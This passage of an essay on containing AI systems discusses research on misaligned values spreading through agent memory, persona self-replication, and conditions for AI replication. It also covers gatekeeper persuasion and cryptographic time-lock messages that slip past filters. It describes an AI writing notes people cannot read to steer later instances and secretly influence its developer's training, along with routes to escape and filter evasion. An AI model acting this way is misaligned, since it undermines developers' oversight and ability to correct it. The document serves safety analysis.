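The dependence on a shared model partly helps somebody guarding a boxed AI, because the AI's numbers are unlikely to affect an unrelated model and don't affect people. But the most receptive receiver is another copy of the same model, which is the one Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy worried about in their guidelines, and developers routinely train new versions of a model on the output of older ones. The dependence may also be weaker for prose than for numbers. Vo and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Aden-Ali and others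 in which natural language carried a trait between models of different designs.

### Values that pass through memory

Deployed AIs can influence one another without any training if later sessions read what earlier ones wrote. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* analyses the risk that misaligned values could spread this way among AIs with long-term memory, which could be a store of notes, a shared body of code or a company's chat channels. Developers have good reason to provide such memory, since people would be much less useful at work without theirs.

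In the analysis's main example, an AI in some situations comes to dislike how its developer treats AIs. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory that people can't read, to make later instances care more about it. Those instances write more notes, and a passing attitude gradually becomes a lasting aim that could lead the AI to secretly try to influence how the developer trains its next model.

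The general argument is that selection will tend to make ambitious values build up in memory, even if they were rare at first. An instance that cares about the distant future has a reason to make later instances care about the same things, while one that only wants to finish today's task does not. Redwood Research adds that ordinary safety testing could miss this. Testers examine a model before its release, when it seldom or never shows the unwanted value, and they can't recreate the long chain of memories that forms later because real use is far larger than any testing budget.

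Whether a rare value becomes common depends on how readily it passes from one session to later ones. *R* is the average number of later sessions that take up the value because of one session that had it. If *R* is 0.5, one affected session leads to a total of two, counting itself, before the chain dies out. If *R* is 1.2, the twentieth round of transmission alone contains about 38 affected sessions. A small change in how readily instances accept their own notes could determine whether the value dies out or spreads, and a test of single sessions would not reveal this.

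*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this kind of epidemic model to groups of agents. It separates the accident that first produces a bad strategy, the contagion that spreads it through messages and shared files, and the recovery when an agent notices and stops. An agent may be very unlikely to invent a harmful shortcut but quite likely to follow one presented as another agent's settled plan. The strategy spreads through text, without any change to the agents' weights.

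In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents with ordinary instructions played games that pit private gain against the common good, and drifted towards antisocial behaviour through interaction alone. Repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) altered the values of some agents in a network and tracked 56 values in the others. Some values spread much more readily than others, and the spread depended strongly on which agents read whose messages. Testing one agent alone would therefore be a poor way to predict how the group behaves.

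Redwood Research called the risk speculative because nobody had yet seen a clear example. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) has since tested it directly with 11 models. When the researchers gave an agent unusual values but no stated goal, in 18 percent of runs it left a memory that led a later, unaltered agent to act on those values. Because the researchers supplied the values, this figure measures how often such values pass on once they exist, and how often they arise in ordinary use is still unknown.

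## Whether to contain the system or the pattern

Personas, preferences and hostile notes can all get out of a model while the model stays where it is. Some writers have argued that containment should therefore apply to information at least as much as to the machine. Put as an argument, the case runs:

1. A program affects the world outside its box only through channels.
2. What passes through a channel is information.
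3. When that information is a pattern, and it reaches a host able to run it or act on it, it has effects whether or not anybody releases the original program.
4. Keepers should therefore specify containment over channels and hosts: what may pass, who or what may receive it, and what the receiver is able to do with it.

The claim about channels is true almost by definition, since a channel is any route by which information leaves the box. This definition leaves out physical effects, such as an overheated server room burning down, but those matter little for a machine with no motors or limbs, so it is also roughly right that only information gets out. The argument depends mostly on the claim about hosts, which is empirical. That claim was true of Clara's factory, and it seems to be true of some models that users gave a Spiral Persona's seed.

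The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, which show that locking up the original program isn't enough, but not that it is pointless. The original can keep producing new patterns for as long as it runs, and switching it off stops this at once.

### Where the argument comes from

These steps come from people who were working on different problems, and some of them might reject the conclusion. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) classified the harms that can follow when true information spreads. His categories, collected in *Types of information hazards*, separate data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. He also listed AI as an information hazard, because the threat could come mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any equipment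 it could first control.

A message from space is a purer example, because no machine arrives. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) pointed out that hostile aliens would need fewer resources to send a harmful message than to send battleships. If the message is a simple picture, astronomers can print it and study it on paper, and any harm must come from its meaning. A long or compressed message needs a computer, which may then be running alien code. Even TeX, the typesetting system many scientists use for their papers, is a full programming language.

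Hippke and Learned thought that people might be able to contain a message that arrived once, at one telescope, but not one that amateurs kept receiving. The message is the same in both cases, but more places hold it in the second. They concluded that nobody could make a complex message safe with certainty, and Yampolskiy later cited this conclusion in arguing that AI is uncontrollable. Yet Hippke and Learned judged the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and strongly encouraged people to read the message.

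In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks what "the AI" refers to. The essay is named after a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah that share one root system, and so can be counted as one organism or thousands. Kulveit thinks an AI character could probably move to a different model if somebody trained that model on enough of the character's conversations. In a story that ChatGPT wrote for the essay, a chatbot tells its user not to bother stealing the weights, since "my real self exists in our conversations". Kulveit advises researchers to check whether a safety conclusion survives different answers to the question of what the individual is. "Keep the AI in the building" fails that check, because it means one thing if the AI is a file of weights and another if it is a character. A rule about which text may reach which machines depends less on what the AI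 is taken to be.

### Replication boundaries

Formal Philosophy's *Pure AI, applied AI, and AI mind viruses* (2026) is the most explicit treatment of this question. The tutorial opens with a scene from a *Terminator* television series in which a damaged killing machine tells a boy that it loves him as he is about to remove its chip. The tutorial deals only with what the machine's words cause the boy to do, not with whether the machine means them.

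The tutorial then distinguishes several things that people conflate as "the AI". An abstract model is mathematics and does nothing. A stored artifact, such as a file of weights, can sit on a disk indefinitely. A deployment is the artifact running on hardware, with users, permissions and tools. A host, in the tutorial's narrower sense, is a person, organisation, script or platform that can copy, preserve, deploy, fund or extend the system. Only a running deployment can act, so only it can replicate itself.

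The tutorial sets five conditions for host-assisted replication. The system produces an output, a host receives it, and the output contributes to something the host believes or does. The host then copies, deploys, funds, protects or extends the system or a descendant of it, and would not have done so without that output. A textbook that teaches readers how a model works does not qualify, because it does not lead to a runnable copy.

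To replicate directly, without a host's help, the system must read itself or an equivalent, write to lasting storage, get computing power, start the new copy, connect it to inputs and outputs, and obtain or bypass authorisation. A keeper can prevent direct replication by blocking any one of these six.

What counts as a copy also needs deciding. An identical file of weights is an easy case. A retrained descendant or a service that behaves similarly is harder, and a new system that somebody builds after reading the old one's output is the hardest. The tutorial warns that a looser standard raises the risk of overclaiming, because a person who builds a new system usually has other reasons for building it too.

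These definitions leave two gaps for a keeper. The first is that every host action on the list benefits an AI system, as does everything in the tutorial's definition of an "AI mind virus". Clara's blueprint copied no AI, funded none and protected none, so it would fall outside both. The second gap comes from the requirement that the output made a difference. Suppose two chatbots each beg the same man to post the same manifesto, and either plea would have been enough. Neither plea made the difference, so by this test neither chatbot replicated, although the manifesto is now online. The test works well for deciding what a particular system caused, but somebody trying to stop the manifesto would do better to count copies.

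### Three invented cases

Suppose Elena guards an AI and refuses its requests for a month. Every night, an automatic backup set up years earlier copies the weights to an outside storage company. Under the 2002 rules, Elena has won. If containment covers patterns, the result depends on what the storage company can do with the copy. Weights on a tape in a vault have no effect, and neither do encrypted weights without the key. But if the company rents out processors and an employee starts the model on them, a second AI that Elena has never spoken to is running.

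Elena's AI has not replicated under Formal Philosophy's rules, because it took no action and other software copied it. That distinction helps in judging the AI's goals, but it doesn't make the second copy any safer. Someone who prefers to contain the system can fairly reply that the weights *are* the system, so copying them out of the building was a release. This reply works, but it gives up the game's assumption of a single machine with a single door.

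Farid has Elena's job at another laboratory. After three weeks he is convinced that the AI is suffering, and he types the command to release it. Nothing happens, because a release needs approval from two other employees who never read the conversations. By the game's standard, the AI has won, because the gatekeeper decided to open the box. Formal Philosophy recommends this arrangement. It assumes that persuasion may succeed and checks whether one persuaded person can bypass the controls.

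But Farid has now heard the AI's case for release and can repeat it. He eats lunch with the two keyholders, who have learned to distrust the machine but will hear the argument from a friend. He may also talk to reporters. Hippke and Learned expected leaks like this to produce a public movement for releasing the alien AI in their scenario, and doubted that a democratic government could resist one. A rule about keys doesn't stop the argument from spreading, so Farid's laboratory also has to consider who might hear it next. On this view, Yudkowsky's secrecy about his games would count as containment, since it kept whatever persuaded his gatekeepers from reaching anyone else.

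Grace, a locksmith, discovers that a popular hotel safe opens if she holds a strong magnet to one corner. She tells some friends, they tell theirs, and within a month there are thefts in several cities. No AI is involved, so a theory about containing AI systems doesn't apply. In Bostrom's terms, this is a clear case of an idea hazard. The four-step argument would apply to the spread in the same way if a boxed AI had found the trick.

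Grace's case shows how far the argument extends, perhaps too far. A laboratory may limit what its own AI sends out, but it has no right to limit what locksmiths tell their friends. A sensible version of the argument would apply only to channels that the keeper owns. If a boxed AI had discovered the magnet trick, its keepers could have contained the trick before anyone read it. Once several people knew it, the laboratory would be in the same position as the makers of Grace's safe, who can't recall the idea and have to fix the lock.

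### Whether the view rules anything out

A bus timetable and a recipe for nerve gas are both information that reaches hosts and changes what they do. If the argument covers both, it may be only a new way of saying that things have causes.

"Information must be contained" becomes a plan only when someone specifies a kind of pattern and a way of telling whether it has got through. "No readable copy of the weights on any computer outside this building" meets that standard because an auditor could find it broken, and Elena's laboratory had broken it without noticing. Hippke and Learned offer another usable rule for messages that people send to the stars, which allows plain text, pictures and music but not code.

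The details are easier to supply for some hosts than for others. A laboratory can list the twelve people who read its AI's answers and the four machines that run its code. But almost anyone can receive a public chatbot's answers, and nobody can list what all the receivers are able to do, so the keeper has to judge the content instead.

### Sorting harmful patterns from useful ones

If keepers have to inspect every pattern, they still have to judge whether the AI's advice is good, which the box was supposed to make unnecessary.

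Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that inspection can fail even when the inspector knows exactly what to look for. Their main result, about a filter that reads messages before they reach a language model, relies on time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that are quick to make and slow to open. In the best-known design, the solver has to square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't speed this up. The maker knows the large number's two prime factors and can use them to find the answer quickly.

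Suppose a puzzle takes a minute to solve and the filter has one second to check each message. An attacker seals a harmful request inside the puzzle. A language model normally makes random choices as it picks its words. The attacker replaces those choices with the puzzle's digits, so the model's output reads like an ordinary question. The receiving model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle in a minute, finds the request and follows it. A filter that is much faster than the receiving model can't distinguish this message from an innocent one.

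Ball and colleagues also proved that for any model, there could be a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. They conclude that an AI's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so safety has to come from inside the model.

Both results depend on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography. The results show that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result about incoming messages also requires the filter to let most innocent messages through, so it doesn't apply to a filter that can refuse nearly everything. Similarly, the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't apply to a container that can refuse harmless programs.

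The proof about incoming messages also depends on the receiving model. The sealed request does nothing unless that model recovers the puzzle, solves it and obeys the instructions inside. A person reading the same message would see an ordinary question, and so would a model trained not to do this. So a keeper who can't improve the filter may still be able to change the model.

Knowledge that is both useful and dangerous would be a problem even for a perfect filter. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, whether or not a system goes rogue. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Alignment is confinement* (2025), he writes, "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use." A pathogen's genetic sequence helps both a vaccine laboratory and someone who wants to start an epidemic, so no label on the sequence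 itself can be right for both.

The harm therefore has to depend on the receiver as well as on the message. If *H*(*m*, *k*) is the harm that follows when host *k* receives message *m*, the worst case is

max *H*(*m*, *k*), over all permitted pairs (*m*, *k*).

A hundred possible messages and ten possible receivers make a thousand pairs. Banning one message removes ten of them, while cutting off one receiver removes a hundred. Governments already regulate dangerous materials this way, licensing laboratories rather than trying to decide whether a chemical is good or bad in general. Licensing also takes judgement, but officials have a lot of practice judging people and institutions. The weakness is that information, unlike a chemical, is easy to copy, so a licensed receiver can pass it on to everybody else.

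### Patterns without hosts

Many people who lost their GPT-4o companions tried to move them to other models by pasting in old conversations. According to *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), this generally doesn't reproduce the character faithfully.

In the experiment, researchers used training instead. They took the prompt for an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained a copy of GPT-4o until it readily adopted the persona. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, this parent model described what a successor should preserve, and the two models generated 50 conversations that fit the description. The researchers then trained a fresh GPT-4o on those conversations, and did the same with Llama 3.3, a model from a different company.

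To see what had carried over, they gave each model seven descriptions of what it might be and asked it to rate them from −2 to +2, without showing it the persona's prompt. They compared the rating for the awakened persona with the average for the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o rated the persona 1.08 points below that average, while the parent rated it 0.88 points above and the offspring 1.38 points above. Llama's rating moved only from 0.25 to 0.42 points above the average. The persona had transferred well to another copy of the same model, and at most slightly to a different model. Each figure comes from only four trials.

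In a second test, the parent saw pairs of answers and had to pick out its own. It was right 58 percent of the time against its GPT-4o offspring and 52 percent against Llama, neither reliably better than guessing. All the models in these comparisons had the persona's full prompt, however, and when the rival was an untrained GPT-4o with the same prompt, the parent picked the rival's answer 78 percent of the time. The prompt alone was evidently enough to fool the parent, so the test shows little about what the training added.

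The persona also had a lot of help from researchers, who decided to run the training, paid for it and set up each step. The result still makes Kulveit's guess about moving characters between models more plausible, at least when the models are closely related.

A pattern without a suitable host may do nothing, which is a good objection to treating every leaked text as an escaped AI. The objection is weaker against an argument that already accounts for hosts. According to the post, OpenAI's control of GPT-4o might not have ended the 2025 wave if the company had been unwilling to train against these personas, or if another developer had given them a refuge. The prompts are still online, and a keeper can't assume that a text which does nothing today will have no effect on a later model.

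### Agents that adapt

A fixed text can't respond to its reader. Hippke and Learned's alien message, for example, could arrive either as an encyclopedia or as an AI that learns our language and answers questions. Both might contain a cure for cancer, but only the AI could offer it in exchange for 10 percent more computing power, or notice that one of the guards has a dying daughter and talk to him about her at night. Nearly everything that Tuxedage and other players described about winning the game depended on responding to the gatekeeper in this way.

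Texts change as people copy them, and versions that spread well become more common. Readers of *Persona Parasitology* disagreed about how much this selection can achieve. One argued that AI personas come out of a company's training process and have nothing like a genome, which is copied from generation to generation with small errors that selection can act on. Another thought that an AI could improve a message deliberately, which would be much faster than waiting for lucky variants. The post's author was "very unsure" but still expected selection to account for much of the improvement, as it has in human culture, where people kept useful ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked.

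A leaflet that persuades one reader in 10,000 will win a hundred supporters from a million readers, but showing it to the same gatekeeper every day adds little. A live AI can try something new on that gatekeeper each day. Keepers should therefore limit how many people see a text and how long any one person spends with an agent.

A text can also regain the ability to adapt if a capable model runs it, so how much the original system matters depends on what other models are available. If a boxed AI is far more capable than anything outside, its persona file would produce only a weak imitation elsewhere, and guarding its weights should come first. If anyone can rent an equally capable model, locking up the original protects much less, and what it writes needs more attention. Anthropic's escaped test model in April 2026 was closer to the first case, since the company had not yet released it.

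### Drawing the box around people

All of these proposals put the boundary around the AI or its outputs. Kulveit (2023), in *Box inversion revisited*, considers putting it around people instead. He first published the idea three years earlier as *Box inversion hypothesis*, after a 2018 retreat where Eric Drexler, Scott Garrabrant and others argued over rival approaches to AI safety.

In the familiar picture, one increasingly powerful AI sits in a box, and people worry that the box will burst. In the other, which Kulveit takes partly from Drexler, humanity is in the box, and people worry that a growing economy of AI services and automated companies around it will slowly crush it. Kulveit claims that the two pictures show much the same situation with the box turned inside out, and that switching between them can expose the hard parts of a problem.

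Kulveit's model is circle inversion, an operation in geometry. It moves a point at distance *d* from the centre of a circle of radius *r* along the line from the centre through that point, to distance *r*²/*d*. If the radius is one metre, a point 10 centimetres from the centre moves out to 10 metres, and a point 10 metres away moves in to 10 centimetres. Positions change, but circles that crossed before still cross afterwards. Kulveit likewise expects problems in AI safety to look different in the two pictures but keep some of their structure.

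| The AI is in the box | People are in the box |
|---|---|
| Part of the AI develops goals of its own | Competition between services produces results that nobody wanted |
| The AI thinks in concepts that people can't follow | Regulators can't classify services that deal mostly with other services |
| The AI manipulates its operator | Services become addictive |
| The AI has to stay correctable as it grows stronger | Security services have to protect people without ruling them |

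Box inversion includes a kind of harm that the argument about patterns does not cover. Kulveit notes that workers receive about 60 percent of national income in developed countries, which gives companies a strong reason to make what people want. He asks what would happen if that share fell a hundredfold, to 0.6 percent. Companies might then mostly serve one another. No gatekeeper would have released an AI, and there might be no harmful text for a filter to catch. In October 2023 he guessed that most of the remaining existential risk from AI came from problems like this.

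People inside the box would need protection, and Kulveit describes three ways their protectors could fail: the AI economy could overpower them, they could become a dictatorship, or they could change into something so inhuman that nobody understood what they were doing. In the last two, the protectors themselves go wrong. The original game left out such failures because the gatekeeper's only task was to refuse.

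Kulveit admits that he has no satisfying formal version. He suggests looking at Markov blankets, a term from statistics for a boundary that carries all the dependence between what is on either side of it:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

Swapping "inside" and "outside" leaves the equation unchanged, which somewhat supports the idea that one boundary can serve both pictures. But the equation describes only what the two sides can learn about each other, and has no term for who built the boundary or who can close it. Engineers can choose an AI's channels before they switch it on, but people already have telephones, jobs and friends. A government that sealed those channels to protect them would be the dictatorship on Kulveit's list.

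The geometry is also imprecise. A reader in 2020 asked whether Kulveit meant a real mathematical mapping or only an analogy, and whether it mattered that the centre of the circle has no corresponding point outside. The 2023 version leaves these questions open, along with the more practical question of where to put the boundary. The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested was also an AI, but it was useful only because it was on the person's side of the boundary. Box inversion gives no rule for deciding which AIs to let in.
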